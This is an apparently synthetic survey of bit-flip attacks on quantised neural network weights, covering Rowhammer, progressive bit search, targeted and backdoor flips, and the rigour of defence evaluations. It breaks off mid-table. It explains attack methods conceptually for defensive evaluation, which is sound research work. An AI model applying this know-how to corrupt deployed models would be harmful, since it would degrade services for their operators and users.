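# Testing defences against bit-flip attacks on neural network weights: black-box and adaptive attackers

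## Bit flips in stored weights and what a defence must show

A bit-flip attack changes the behaviour of a neural network by inverting chosen bits of its stored weights. The weights are the numbers, often millions or billions of them, that a network learns in training and uses to turn an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "dog". While the network runs, the computer's memory holds them as zeros and ones. Inverting a few of these bits can make the network give wrong answers to everyone who uses it, even though the program and its inputs are unchanged. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on image classifiers and language models, and have proposed many defences. Judging a test of such a defence requires knowing how memory stores a weight and why so few flips can do so much harm.

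### How memory holds an 8-bit weight

Developers often convert a trained network's weights into small integers, usually of 8 bits, because these take less memory and energy than the floating-point numbers used in training. The result is a quantised model. In the scheme that Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, used, each layer of the network has a step size, equal to the largest weight in the layer divided by 127, and each weight is an integer code multiplied by that step. The code is in two's complement, the usual binary format for signed integers. If the eight bits from left to right are b7 to b0, then

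code = −128·b7 + 64·b6 + 32·b5 + 16·b4 + 8·b3 + 4·b2 + 2·b1 + b0.

The code 5 is therefore 00000101, since 4 + 1 = 5. Flipping its top bit gives 10000101, which is −128 + 5 = −123. Flipping its lowest bit gives 4. Each position has its own effect:

| Bit flipped in 00000101 | New code | Change |
|---|---|---|
| b7 (top) | −123 | −128 |
| b6 | 69 | +64 |
| b5 | 37 | +32 |
| b4 | 21 | +16 |
| b3 | 13 | +8 |
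| b2 | 1 | −4 |
| b1 | 7 | +2 |
| b0 (lowest) | 4 | −1 |

Flipping the bit at position j changes the code by 2^j, and flipping the top bit changes the weight by half its range, as Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026) note in *SANAI*. If the largest weight in a layer is 0.5, the step is about 0.004, and flipping the top bit turns a weight of 0.02 into −0.48. This makes a weak connection one of the strongest in its layer and reverses its sign.

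Quantisation limits the damage a single bit flip can do. The exponent of a floating-point weight sets its order of magnitude, so flipping one exponent bit can make the weight enormous. Rakin, He and Fan found that one flip of the top exponent bit could break a full-precision model. An 8-bit code always stays between −128 and 127, so an attacker usually needs several carefully chosen flips.

### Rowhammer

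The attacker also needs a way to change memory without permission to write to it. Most of the literature assumes Rowhammer, a flaw in DRAM, the main memory of most computers. DRAM stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Repeatedly accessing one row disturbs the neighbouring rows and flips some of their bits. The 2014 study that established the effect found that more than 80% of the modules tested, from the three major manufacturers, were vulnerable (Mutlu, 2023, *Retrospective*).

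Rowhammer can flip only some memory cells, and which ones depends on the individual chip, as Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*. Manufacturers have also added countermeasures, including error-correcting memory, which stores extra check bits so that it can repair small errors. Still, *GPUHammer* (2025) presented the first Rowhammer attack on Nvidia graphics processors with GDDR6 memory, with flips that degraded the accuracy of machine-learning models by up to 80%. For the next year, Nvidia recommended error-correcting memory as a defence. *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (Amir, September 2026) reported on GPUThor, an attack that defeats that protection.

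### Ruining a model or redirecting it

An untargeted attack aims to ruin the model's overall accuracy. Researchers usually count it as successful when accuracy falls to about the level of random guessing, which is 10% on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and 0.1% on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes.

A targeted attack makes the model misclassify inputs the attacker chooses. In *T-BFA* (2020), Rakin, He and colleagues flipped 27 of the 88 million weight bits of ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, after which the model labelled every ImageNet picture of a hen as a goose. It still classified 59.35% of the validation images correctly, compared with close to 70% for an undamaged ResNet-18. This drop was far less conspicuous than a collapse in accuracy, though an operator who tracked accuracy would have noticed it. *Aegis* (2023), by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, describes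 narrower attacks. One makes the model misclassify a single chosen image with fewer than eight flips on average, and others plant a backdoor, so that the model errs only when an input carries a pattern the attacker designed.

Untargeted and targeted attacks are not sharply distinct. Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020) found in *DeepHammer* that their untargeted attack drove nearly all of the model's answers into one class instead of scattering them at random. When they ran the same search on a batch of images from a class they had picked, 18 flips sent 99.63% of all test images into that class.

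### Progressive bit search

ResNet-18 has about 93 million weight bits, far too many for an attacker to try every combination of flips. Progressive bit search, published by Rakin, He and Fan in 2019, chooses the flips one at a time. The attacker runs a small batch of test inputs through the model and computes the loss, a number that grows as the model's answers get worse. The gradient of the loss estimates how strongly each bit affects it. In each layer, the attacker flips the bit with the largest estimated effect, measures the resulting loss, and flips the bit back. The attacker then applies the most damaging of these flips and repeats the search on the altered model until accuracy has fallen far enough. The method requires a white-box attacker, who knows the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients. The attacker also needs some test data, but not the training data.

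With this method, Rakin and colleagues reduced the accuracy of an 8-bit ResNet-18 on ImageNet from 69.50% to 0.1% by flipping a median of 13 of its 93,516,096 bits over five trials. (The full-precision version had an accuracy of 69.8%.) When they flipped 100 bits at random, accuracy fell by only about 0.6%.

These flips took place in software, but *DeepHammer* was an early demonstration on real memory. Yao, Rakin and Fan attacked 12 network architectures across four datasets of images and speech, and needed between 2 and 24 flips to bring each model close to chance accuracy, within minutes. Because only certain cells in real memory can be flipped, they restricted the search to bits that the attacker could flip. The limited choice of cells can protect a model. Their test machine had about 600,000 vulnerable cells, and when they simulated memory with a thousandth as many, the attack failed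 on the small network ResNet-20 but still succeeded on AlexNet and VGG-11.

### The gap between chosen and random flips

Part of the gap between 13 chosen flips and 100 random ones comes from how much each flip changes a weight. A random flip is equally likely to hit any of a weight's eight bits, so half of all random flips move a weight by 8 steps or fewer, which is about 6% of the largest weight in the layer. *ZeBRA* (2021) cites an earlier finding that progressive bit search tends to select top bits, which turns small weights into very large ones.

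The choice of weight must matter a great deal, as well as the position of the bit within it. Of 100 random flips, about 12 land on a top bit, almost as many as the whole 2019 attack used, yet the model is barely affected. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) also concludes that only a tiny subset of the top bits, which carry the sign, causes catastrophic damage when flipped. The effect of each flip depends on the others too. Yao and colleagues found that extra flips beyond the planned set made the attack weaker, so hitting more bits does not necessarily do more harm.

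Many designers of defences have built on this gap. They reason that if an attacker can still flip bits but can't control which ones, the attack becomes random error, which quantised models tolerate well. In *ObfusBFA*, Yan, Qiu and Zhang (2025) state as their premise that the bits an attack depends on make up less than 0.01% of the total, and that flips elsewhere rarely matter. Abumandour and colleagues found, however, that this tolerance holds only for flips spread over all the parameter bits. The gap also makes more conventional protection practical, since a defender may need to guard only a small part of the model.

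### Four families of defence

A defender can harden the model by training or rebuilding it so that each flip does less harm. One method is binarisation, which restricts weights to −1 and +1 so that no flip can turn a small weight into a huge one. A milder method adds a training penalty that draws the weights into two clusters, one positive and one negative, which leaves fewer small weights to inflate. He, Rakin and colleagues (2020) studied both in *Defending and Harnessing the Bit-Flip Based Adversarial Weight Attack* and reported that the attacker needed 19.3 times as many flips on ResNet-20 and 480.1 times as many on VGG-11 to do the same damage. These figures differ by a factor of about 25, so a result on one network is a poor guide to the result on another. Hardening usually requires retraining, and it often lowers accuracy even when nobody attacks.

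**Detecting and restoring.** The defender lets the flips happen, then tries to detect them and repair the model. Some schemes store a short signature of each group of weights and compare it with the weights in memory while the model runs. Others monitor the network's behaviour. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) records statistics of each layer's activity, such as the share of zeros, and feeds them to a small classifier that raises an alarm. The repair step then moves abnormal weights towards the values typical of their layer. The paper reports detection rates of up to 98% on vision models and between 74% and 95% on language models. Repair returned vision models to nearly their original accuracy but only partly restored language models, because moving a weight towards a typical value does not recover its original value.

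An error-correcting code adds check bits to a block of data so that the system can recover the exact original if the number of errors in the block stays within a fixed limit. Checking every weight bit this way adds a large overhead. In *SANAI*, Rahaman and colleagues therefore protect only the high-order bits of the most sensitive layers, and store the check bits in the low-order bits of less important weights, so the model needs no extra memory. A progressive bit search that flipped 500 bits reduced an unprotected ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 10.1%, and error correction restored it to 94.9%. Their fault model assumes that errors occur in the protected layers but not in the weights that hold the check bits, which substantially favours the defence when the errors come from an attacker rather than from chance.

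**Shuffling or obfuscating the layout.** If the places where weights are stored in memory change in ways the attacker cannot follow, a flip aimed at a critical bit should land on some other bit. *HammerDodger*, by Gongye, Luo and colleagues, shuffles the network's channels (the parallel feature maps within a layer) while it runs, and adds a monitor that checks the model's integrity. ObfusBFA inserts random dummy operations, which shift the addresses of whatever follows them. *DNN-Defender*, by Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), swaps the memory rows that hold sensitive weights with randomly chosen rows. On CIFAR-10, their protected model kept 91.71% accuracy under an attack that left the unprotected one at 10.9%, and they describe the targeted attack as reduced to "a random attack level". Their later design, *DRAM-Locker*, combines row swapping with a table of locks and aims at the same level.

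A single design may draw on more than one family. *SANAI* corrects errors but also uses a secret key to scatter neighbouring weights across different blocks. It scatters them because progressive bit search tends to hit weights that lie close together. With neighbouring weights in the same block, the 500 flips pushed between 9 and 49 blocks past the limit of the code. When Rahaman and colleagues scattered the weights, no block exceeded the limit in five of the six settings they tried.

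### When the attacker changes tactics

Most of the figures above record how a defence fared against an attacker who pursued one goal with one method, but an attacker who meets resistance can change either. Yao, Rakin and Fan tested the simplest case on VGG-16. They searched for bits to attack, assumed the defender had then made those bits impossible to flip, and searched again among the rest, for ten rounds in all. The attack did not become markedly weaker. The 13 bits that ruin a model's accuracy are therefore only one of a great many such sets, and protecting them blocks only that set of flips.

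For an attacker, changing the goal of the attack can be as effective as changing which bits to flip. Binarising a model greatly increases the number of flips an untargeted attack needs, but it can reduce the number a backdoor attack needs. Wang and colleagues tested a binarised model against TBT, a method that plants a backdoor by altering the network's final layer. TBT needed 206 flips on the ordinary model but only 50 on the binarised one to reach a similar success rate.

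Repeating the original attack and counting flips would not have revealed either weakness. A test of a defence must include attackers who change tactics by rerunning the search on the defended model, flipping bits that the defender left unguarded, or aiming for a particular wrong answer instead of ruining the model.

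## What the attacker is assumed to know and to be able to do

How far an attacker can change tactics depends on what the attacker knows about the model and about the defence. Knowledge of the model can include its architecture, its weights, data similar to its training data, and the outputs it returns. Knowledge of the defence can include whether there is one, how it works, and what the defender keeps hidden, such as a key or a permutation (the defence secret). An attacker can know everything about one and nothing about the other. Papers on bit-flip attacks often don't distinguish the two, usually because they use "black-box" and "white-box" loosely.

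### Two kinds of knowledge

*Deep-Dup* (Rakin, Luo and colleagues, 2020) describes a black-box attacker who sees the model's outputs and has a sample of test data, but knows neither the architecture nor the weights. The attack corrupts weights on their way from memory to a shared chip instead of flipping stored bits, but it raises the same questions about what the attacker knows. CoarseHammer, an attack by Abumandour and colleagues, needs no weights, gradients or data, but its attacker knows the operator graph (the operations the network performs and how they connect) and the shape of each tensor (array of numbers).

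The attackers in Deep-Dup and CoarseHammer both count as black-box because neither has the weights, but each knows something the other doesn't. Withholding detailed outputs would hamper the Deep-Dup attacker, who uses them to measure the damage each fault does, but would hardly affect the CoarseHammer attacker. Among other attacks, ZeBRA needs the weights but no test data, and B3FA needs only part of the weights and no data, according to a comparison by Abumandour and colleagues.

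An attack labelled black-box may still require specific knowledge or data. The attacker in Deep-Dup must know when weights, rather than input data, are travelling to the chip. *DeepShuffle* (Luo, Rakin and colleagues), a later defence against Deep-Dup, summarises the attack's black-box setting as one without training or test data. However, the original setting allowed a sample of test data, and DeepShuffle's own untargeted tests gave the attacker 64 or 128 test images. Rakin and colleagues warn that papers define "black-box" and "white-box" differently, so a reader has to check each paper's assumptions.

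What the attacker knows of the defence matters just as much. An attacker may be unaware of the defence, may know the method, or may know both the method and its secret. Crossing these possibilities with knowledge of the weights gives a grid:

| | Unaware of the defence | Knows the method | Knows the method and the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Has the weights (white-box)** | Applies flips computed on the undefended model, as in the tests of HammerDodger | Knows everything except the random numbers, as in Aegis and ObfusBFA | Holds the key, as in one test of SANAI |
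| **Lacks the weights (black-box)** | Runs the Deep-Dup search unchanged against DeepShuffle | Runs the same search with more effort, knowing that the weights move | Not tested in any of these papers |

In a replayed attack, the attacker has the weights but does not know about the defence, so they compute the best flips on the undefended model and apply them unchanged. Gongye and colleagues tested HammerDodger, which shuffles a network's channels, against this attack. They prepared 20 sets of flips for each network and generated 4,000 random shuffles to measure the effect. If the defence works, the attack fails because the flips land in the wrong places.

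A black-box attacker who knows about the shuffling cannot compute which bits matter, but does not rely on an outdated list of bit positions as the replayed attack does. This attacker can look for damage that shuffling does not prevent, so stopping the replayed attack is no evidence that a defence would stop this attacker.

Luo and colleagues tested an attacker who lacks the weights but knows that the defender shuffles them. They call this a "white-box threat model" because the attacker knows the principle of the defence. The attacker used the same trial-and-error search as before, with more trials in each round. The test therefore does not show that DeepShuffle can withstand a search based on the model's gradients, the kind of attack that "white-box" usually implies.

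### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have also had to decide what to assume an attacker knows. Kerckhoffs's principle, which Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883, holds that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key becomes public. Attackers can learn a method from a published paper, a copied program or a former employee, and a defender can replace a key, which is small, more easily than a method.

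Yan and colleagues invoke the principle for ObfusBFA, assuming that the attacker knows the algorithms and the kinds of dummy operation the defender inserts, but cannot predict how many are inserted or where.

Under this principle, a paper that proposes a defence has to state exactly what the secret is and give the attacker in its tests everything else. It also needs to explain why the attacker cannot guess or observe the secret, and it helps to know how much protection is left if the secret leaks.

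It can be hard to state exactly what a defence keeps secret. ObfusBFA's secret is a set of random numbers, but Yan and colleagues also assume that the attacker cannot see the transformed model. The defence depends equally on this assumption, because anyone with both the original and transformed models could compare them and find the insertions. Gongye and colleagues describe an attacker who can read the victim's memory, and who might therefore soon learn ObfusBFA's random numbers.

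Testers also have to design the attack around what the attacker knows. Aegis adds extra exits to a network, points where it can answer early, and randomly chooses which exits may answer each query. Wang and colleagues gave their adaptive attacker full knowledge of this design and rewrote the attacks to target every exit at once. In the adaptive attacks on ObfusBFA, the main change Yan and colleagues describe is a larger number of flips. Both attackers know the method, but only the one tested against Aegis uses that knowledge to choose different targets.

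Secrets also differ in how long they last. Aegis draws new random numbers for every query, so an attacker who learns one choice does not learn the next. SANAI's key determines where the error-correcting check bits go and which weights they protect together. It stays in use until the defender encodes the model again.

A company can keep its weights private without violating Kerckhoffs's principle, and doing so gives the attacker one more obstacle. But the weights are a poor secret for a defence to rely on, because they are large files that many machines and people may handle, and replacing them after a leak could mean retraining the model.

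### The assumptions of seven papers

The table lists what each paper assumes its attacker knows and can do. The last column gives limits on the location and number of faults.

| Work | Knowledge of the model | Knowledge of the defence | Faults allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-Dup, Rakin and colleagues | Black-box version: outputs and sample test data, but no architecture or weights | No defence in place | Chosen packets of weights in transit |
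| DeepShuffle, Luo and colleagues | As in Deep-Dup's black-box version | None in the main tests; the shuffling principle in one further test | Up to 1,000 rounds in the main tests; no limit in the further test |
| HammerDodger, Gongye and colleagues | All parameters; can read memory | Not spelled out, but the attacker can find moved bits at once | About a dozen flips considered realistic, one per memory page; the tests drop the page limit |
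| Aegis, Wang and colleagues | Everything | Everything except the live random numbers | Exact flips: 50 in the main tests, up to 500 in others |
| ObfusBFA, Yan and colleagues | Original weights, gradients and training data, but not the transformed model | The full method, but not the random numbers | The victim's data and program code in main memory |
| SANAI, Rahaman and colleagues | The weights | Varies by test, from nothing to the method and the key | Up to 500 flips on image models and over a million on a language model; the basic fault model spares the check bits |
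| CoarseHammer, Abumandour and colleagues | Operator graph and tensor shapes, but no weights, data or gradients | Tested against two defences, neither with a secret | Any bit within certain small tensors |

A paper can describe one attacker and test another, as HammerDodger does. To decide how often to shuffle, Gongye and colleagues assume an attacker who finds the critical bits the instant a shuffle ends but is too slow to flip them before the next one. The attacker in their experiments uses flips prepared in advance and never looks for the bits' new positions. The experiments therefore don't test whether the next shuffle comes before an attacker can flip the relocated bits.

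### Public weights, private fine-tunes and insiders

If a company runs a model whose weights anyone can download, an attacker can have white-box knowledge without ever seeing the company's memory or files or querying its service. The attacker can compute gradients on a private copy of the model and search for damaging flips for as long as they like. Yan and colleagues include this case in their threat model for ObfusBFA because a victim may well be using a popular open-source model.

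"White-box" thus describes only what the attacker knows and does not imply a break-in. Limiting queries does not protect an open-weight service, because the attacker runs the search elsewhere and leaves no trace in the company's logs. The attacker may still not know the stored model's quantisation settings, its layout or any defence secret. If the company quantised the model with a standard tool, the attacker can probably reproduce that step too. Tests against black-box attackers therefore give little assurance for an open-weight service, and any defence that relies on hiding something has to rely on its own secret.

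An attacker who targets a private fine-tune is harder to classify. The company takes a public model and trains it further on its own data, so the attacker has the original weights but not the ones in use. This attacker is black-box by the definition used here, yet knows the architecture exactly and the weights approximately. *Invisible Hands*, an attack that Abumandour and colleagues summarise, uses similar knowledge. It ranks the weights of a public language model that has the same architecture as the victim, then flips the same bits in the victim.

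Whether such flips still work depends on how far fine-tuning moves the weights. Abumandour and colleagues argue that a list of flips computed from the earlier weights becomes outdated, but they do not measure how much less effective it becomes. Their claim calls for some caution, because when they fine-tuned six networks, five for images and one for speech commands, for 50 epochs (passes through the training data), at most 40.1% of the 8-bit weights in any network changed value.

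Rahaman and colleagues report a related finding about SANAI's hidden check bits, which small changes to the weights could destroy. Ten epochs of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 left every check bit readable at the two lower learning rates they tried, and made at most 0.004% unreadable at the highest. Both experiments show that a fine-tuned model can stay close to its starting point, though neither shows that flips chosen before fine-tuning still work afterward. A defender who counts on a private fine-tune for protection should compute an attack on the public model and try it on the private one.

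Kerckhoffs's principle applies only if the key stays secret, so it does not cover an insider who has the key. Rahaman and colleagues tested this case and found that the attacker could again cause more errors in a block than SANAI can correct, though the same number of errors did less damage than under a public layout that kept neighbouring weights together. In Rahaman and colleagues' configuration for language models, an attacker who flips only sign bits cannot overload a block even with the key, because each block covers 12 weights and can correct 12 errors.

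It also matters whether the insider saw the key once or can keep reading it. A defender can shut out an insider who saw it once by re-encoding the model with a new key. Rahaman and colleagues report that protecting their largest vision model takes a few minutes, and ObfusBFA can produce a new arrangement in under a second. Neither method helps against an insider who can read each new secret as the system creates it.

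### Where the faults can fall

An attacker who can reach more of the memory can do more damage than another with the same knowledge. SANAI's basic fault model assumes that the check bits stay free of errors. Under this assumption, a protected ResNet-18 kept 93.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with random errors in 12% of the bits. Accuracy was 89.3% when Rahaman and colleagues also allowed errors in the layers that hold the check bits. An attacker who targeted the check bits would probably do more harm than these random errors.

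Most defences designed for stored parameters protect only the weights, according to Abumandour and colleagues, and leave out the biases, which a network adds to the results of each layer. In one earlier defence, the designers reasoned that the biases take up too little memory for an attacker to hit precisely. CoarseHammer targets these small bias tensors, which common software loads into main memory along with the weights.

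The hardware can also put part of the model out of the attacker's reach. In the system that Luo and colleagues used, the first and last layers run on an ordinary processor, where the attacker's faults cannot affect them. They give this as the main reason why undefended models held up better there than on hand-built hardware. The number of attack rounds they report may therefore not apply to a system that exposes every layer.

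### How many flips, and how exact

Researchers disagree about how many flips an attacker can manage. Gongye and colleagues consider about a dozen realistic, because reliably flipping more than one bit in each 4-kilobyte page of memory is difficult. An 8-bit ResNet-20 fills only 68 pages, so a limit of one flip per page would cap the attack at 68 flips. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that 24 flips take several hours even on high-quality memory modules. They set their main limit at 50 flips and describe an attacker with 500 as unrealistically strong.

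How well a defence appears to work can depend on how many bits the attacker is allowed to flip. On one network protected by Aegis, the backdoor attack ProFlip had a success rate of 20.3% with 50 flips and 58.3% with 500.

Some of these limits now look low, at least for attackers who do not need exact bits. On a desktop computer, Abumandour and colleagues flipped an average of about 449 bits in the target tensors of a language model each time the model loaded. They did not choose which bits within those tensors would flip, so their result does not show that an attacker could flip hundreds of chosen bits.

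A simple probability model from the same paper shows how much the demand for exact bits costs. Suppose the attacker can choose among m pages of memory, and each cell can be flipped with probability p. The attack needs r particular bits, each in a different page of the model, and the attacker divides the m pages evenly among them. The chance that a suitable cell exists for one of these bits is then 1 − (1 − p)^(m/r). All r bits must succeed, so

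probability of success = (1 − (1 − p)^(m/r))^r.

In one gigabyte of memory (262,144 pages) where one cell in 100 million can be flipped, an attacker has about a 0.26% chance of finding a place to flip one specific bit. A white-box attack on ResNet-20 needs 28 specific bits on average, and the chance of finding places for all 28 is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹³. For each of the six image and speech networks in the CoarseHammer study, an attacker who accepts any bit in the target tensors has at least a 94.8% chance of landing one flip.

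Real memory is usually more vulnerable than this. Earlier measurements on 40 modules found a median of 33 flippable bits per million, but even at that rate the formula gives less than one chance in 10¹⁶ for a fixed list of 28 bits. DeepHammer avoids the problem by searching only among bits that the attacker can flip. A test that lets the attacker flip any bit on a list therefore assumes a stronger attacker than real memory is likely to allow. A defence that withstands this test should also withstand the same attack under tighter limits, but the test does not cover an attacker who needs no list.

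### Whether a crash counts

Flips can also crash a program, but Yan and colleagues do not count a bit as critical if flipping it only causes a crash. They studied flips in program code, which ObfusBFA protects along with the weights, by reversing each of 154,554 conditional jumps (points where a program chooses between two paths) in a widely used mathematics library. Of these changes, 85 reduced an image classifier's accuracy and another 148 made the program crash or run out of time. Counting those 148 as successes would raise the number of harmful changes from 85 to 233.

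A crash thwarts an attacker who wants wrong answers to go unnoticed, because it alerts the operator and usually leads to a fresh copy of the model being loaded, but it is the goal of an attacker who wants to take the service offline. Defences that stop the program when they detect tampering, such as BitShield, prevent wrong answers, but an attacker who can trigger the alarm repeatedly can keep the service down.

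## Measuring how much harder a defence makes the attack

Few defences make a bit-flip attack impossible, and one that turns an attack of ten minutes into an attack of a month may be good enough. Researchers therefore try to measure how much attacker effort a defence adds. The simplest measure is a ratio. For a goal g, such as cutting a model's accuracy to 11%,

effort ratio for g = effort needed with the defence / effort needed without it.

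An effort ratio of 1 means the defence made no difference, and a ratio below 1 means it made the attack easier. For example, in *Defending and Harnessing the Bit-Flip Based Adversarial Weight Attack*, by He and colleagues, progressive bit search needed a mean of 28 flips to ruin an 8-bit ResNet-20 and 541 to ruin a version with binarised weights, which gives an effort ratio of 541/28, or 19.3.

Some papers report a percentage increase or a difference instead of a ratio. A ratio of 19.3 is an increase of 1,832%, which sounds far more impressive. *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports the difference in flips. A difference means little without the starting point. Fifty extra flips make the attack 11 times as hard if the undefended model fell after 5, but only 1.1 times as hard if it fell after 500.

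Ratios have the opposite weakness when the attack needs very few flips to begin with. In *Bit-Flips Attack and Defense*, the public code for progressive bit search, the developer elliothe gives an example in which a single flip cuts the ImageNet accuracy of an 8-bit MobileNet-V2 from 71.1% to about 0.2%. A defence that forced the attacker to make two flips would double the number required but provide almost no protection.

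### Flips, rounds, queries and time

Attacker effort can be measured in at least four units: flips (bits changed in memory), rounds (passes through the attack's cycle of choosing a fault and causing it), queries (inputs sent to the victim's model), and elapsed time. They have no fixed conversion rate. In progressive bit search, each round adds one flip, and the attacker searches on a private copy of the model without querying the victim. In Deep-Dup's black-box search, the attacker tries several faults in each round and judges each by the victim's outputs, so one round can require many queries.

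Finding a bit and flipping it also take very different amounts of time. elliothe puts the search at about 2 seconds per bit for ResNet-18 with 128 sample images, while Gongye and colleagues assume that flipping a bit in a chosen memory row takes dozens of seconds. A defence that made the search ten times slower would therefore barely delay the attack, especially as the attacker can search in advance. Shuffling the weights every second may not change how many flips ruin the model, but it leaves the attacker less time to make each one, a benefit that a ratio measured in flips would not capture.

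### Runs that end before the goal

If the attacker uses up a budget of 500 flips and the model still works, the test gives only a lower bound on the effort needed. A successful attack could take 501 flips or 50,000.

RA-BNN is a network whose weights and activations (the values passed between layers) are both binary. In the paper that introduced it, 5,000 bit flips reduced its ImageNet accuracy from 60.9% to 37.1%, and an ordinary binary network's from 51.9% to 4.3%. This is a fair comparison of the damage done by 5,000 flips, but it doesn't give the ratio of the effort needed to reduce each network to chance accuracy, because neither reached it. It doesn't even give a lower bound on that ratio, because the effort needed for the ordinary network is also unknown.

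The mean number of flips is underestimated when some attacks reach the flip budget without succeeding. Suppose five attacks on a defended model each have a budget of 50 flips. Three succeed, after 20, 25 and 30 flips, and two fail. Averaging only the successes gives 25 flips. Counting each failure as 50 gives 35, which is still too low because those attacks would have needed more than 50. The median is exactly 30, because more than half the attacks succeeded.

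Abumandour and colleagues handle this better than most. They state their flip limits (32 for image and speech networks, 64 for language models), report the share of runs that succeed within them, and plot how that share grows with each flip. However, their main medians cover only successful runs. At the lowest success rate they report, 81.5%, half of all runs equals about 61% of the successful ones. The median over all runs is therefore the number of flips within which 61% of successful runs finished, which may well be higher than the published median.

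A run can also stop early because the attacker wrongly appears to have succeeded. When Abumandour and colleagues ran progressive bit search on ResNet50 and MobileNetV1, the search stopped once accuracy on its own small batch of images reached chance, but accuracy on the separate evaluation images was still slightly above chance. Bai and colleagues found a larger gap when they attacked models trained with the clustering penalty. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor method TBT needed fewer extra flips than their own attack, but its attack success rate was only 52.3%, so its flip count alone makes the defence look weaker than it is.

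### The same network, trained five times

Even with complete runs and a single unit, an effort ratio can come from chance. Hector, Moëllic and colleagues (2022) measured this variation on undefended models in *A Closer Look at Evaluating the Bit-Flip Attack Against Deep Neural Networks*. They trained ResNet-20 and VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 five times each, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They then attacked each trained model five times with progressive bit search, using a different random set of 256 training images each time. For each model, they recorded the mean number of flips needed to push accuracy below 75%, 50%, 25% and 11%.

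| Accuracy goal | ResNet-20, mean flips across the five models | Largest / smallest | VGG-11, mean flips across the five models | Largest / smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.6 to 3.6 | 2.3 | 3.0 to 4.0 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 2.4 to 6.6 | 2.8 | 6.6 to 9.0 | 1.4 |
| 25% | 3.6 to 12.4 | 3.4 | 13.2 to 19.6 | 1.5 |
| 11% | 7.0 to 27.4 | 3.9 | 42.6 to 113.2 | 2.7 |

Suppose a researcher trains an ordinary VGG-11 with one seed and a "defended" VGG-11 with another, but the defence has no effect. If the two models happen to be the ones that need 42.6 and 113.2 flips to reach 11%, the researcher will report an effort ratio of 2.7. At the 50% goal, the same models need 6.6 and 9.0 flips, a ratio of 1.4.

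These are the extremes of five models, so most pairs would lie closer together. But testing only one trained model doesn't show where in the range it falls. An easier goal doesn't always remove the variation, since the ResNet-20 models still differ by a factor of 2.8 at 50%. Chance variation of this size could explain a reported doubling or tripling, but not the 19.3-fold figure for binarisation.

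The problem is worst for defences that require retraining, because retraining gives the defended model different weights from the undefended one. If a defence shuffles or encodes a finished model, the tester can avoid the problem by attacking the same trained weights with and without the defence. The attacker's choice of images still adds variation. For the VGG-11 model that needed 113.2 flips on average, the standard deviation over the five attacks was almost 52, so the mean has a standard error of about 23 flips.

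### Why the last few points of accuracy cost so much

Most of this variation comes from the end of the attack. Averaged over the five VGG-11 models, Hector and colleagues' attacker needed about 15 flips to reach 25% accuracy and 73 to reach 11%. About four-fifths of the flips therefore came after accuracy had fallen to 25%, when the classifier was already useless. For ResNet-20, the share was just over half.

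The location of the flips helps explain this. In ResNet-20, the first layer and the group of layers after it received half of the flips and accounted for 73% of the damage. The last group of convolutional layers received over a fifth of the flips but accounted for less than 6% of the damage. Errors near the input do more damage because they pass through more layers and grow on the way.

The choice of goal can also change which network appears more robust, and by how much. VGG-11 needs on average 3.8 times as many flips as ResNet-20 when the goal is 11%, but only 1.2 times as many when it is 75%.

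Hector and colleagues use these results to argue for a stated attacker budget. Papers on the attack rarely set a maximum number of flips, so the attacker in their tests can continue until the model's accuracy falls to chance. Real attackers can cause only a limited number of faults, and each additional fault increases the risk of detection. Hector and colleagues therefore say that tests must fix a budget or at least report results for several goals of increasing severity. Their case seems strong, and reporting several goals requires no extra runs, because a single run down to 11% accuracy passes through the less severe goals.

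They also changed the initial learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01, which had no visible effect on ResNet-20. On VGG-11, the lower rate added almost 20 to the number of flips needed to reduce accuracy to 20%. On a small fully connected network that recognised handwritten digits, the number of flips needed to reduce accuracy to chance differed by about 45 between the two rates. Researchers who retrain a model with both a new defence and a new learning rate can easily credit the defence with the effect of the learning rate.

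### A published baseline that did not reproduce

The denominator of an effort ratio, the number of flips the attack needs against the undefended model, should be checked as carefully as the numerator. Hector and colleagues noticed that He and colleagues had published two different figures for the same undefended VGG-11. The attack needed an average of 56.6 flips in one experiment (standard deviation 35.2) and 16.4 in the other (standard deviation 1.14). When Hector and colleagues ran the original code, they got an average close to 56.

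The original team had supplied a model that needed only 10 flips, but its weights were unusual. In each layer, all of them were close to zero except one, which had a size of about 3. The largest weight in a layer sets the step size for that layer in an 8-bit model, so flipping the top bit of a near-zero weight changed it by about 3. None of the five VGG-11 models that Hector and colleagues trained had weights like this.

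The discrepancy matters because a low baseline inflates the ratio. If the 480.1-fold figure for binarised VGG-11 was calculated from the baseline of 16.4 flips, using 56.6 instead would reduce it to about 139-fold, which is still a large gain but less than a third of the published one.

### An easier attack on one layer

The effort measured in a successful attack, such as the number of bit flips, is an upper bound on what the best attacker would need, because another attack may succeed with less. A run that ends before the attack succeeds gives a lower bound, but only for the attack that the tester used.

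Hector and colleagues built a network called C-CNN by putting one convolutional layer in front of a fully connected network. The largest gradients in this network lie near the output, so progressive bit search made nearly all its flips in the last layer. When they restricted the same search to the first layer, it brought accuracy down to 20% with over 50 fewer flips.

Progressive bit search missed the better attack because it compares flips one at a time. A single flip does more harm in the last layer, but several flips together do more harm in the first, because their errors spread through all the later layers. The restriction doesn't always help the attacker. On the fully connected network without the extra layer, the restricted attack needed about 40 more flips to reach 50%. A tester therefore has to try both attacks and use the lower flip count.

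A poor search can bias the effort ratio in either direction. The defence looks stronger than it is if the search does badly on the defended model, and weaker if it does badly on the undefended one, because the baseline is then too high. The most misleading case is a defence that hinders one particular search without removing the vulnerable bits.

### Binarised weights under different attacks

Binarisation shows how far the ratio can depend on the attack. Researchers have tested binary models with several methods:

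| Attack | Model | Result with binarised weights |
|---|---|---|
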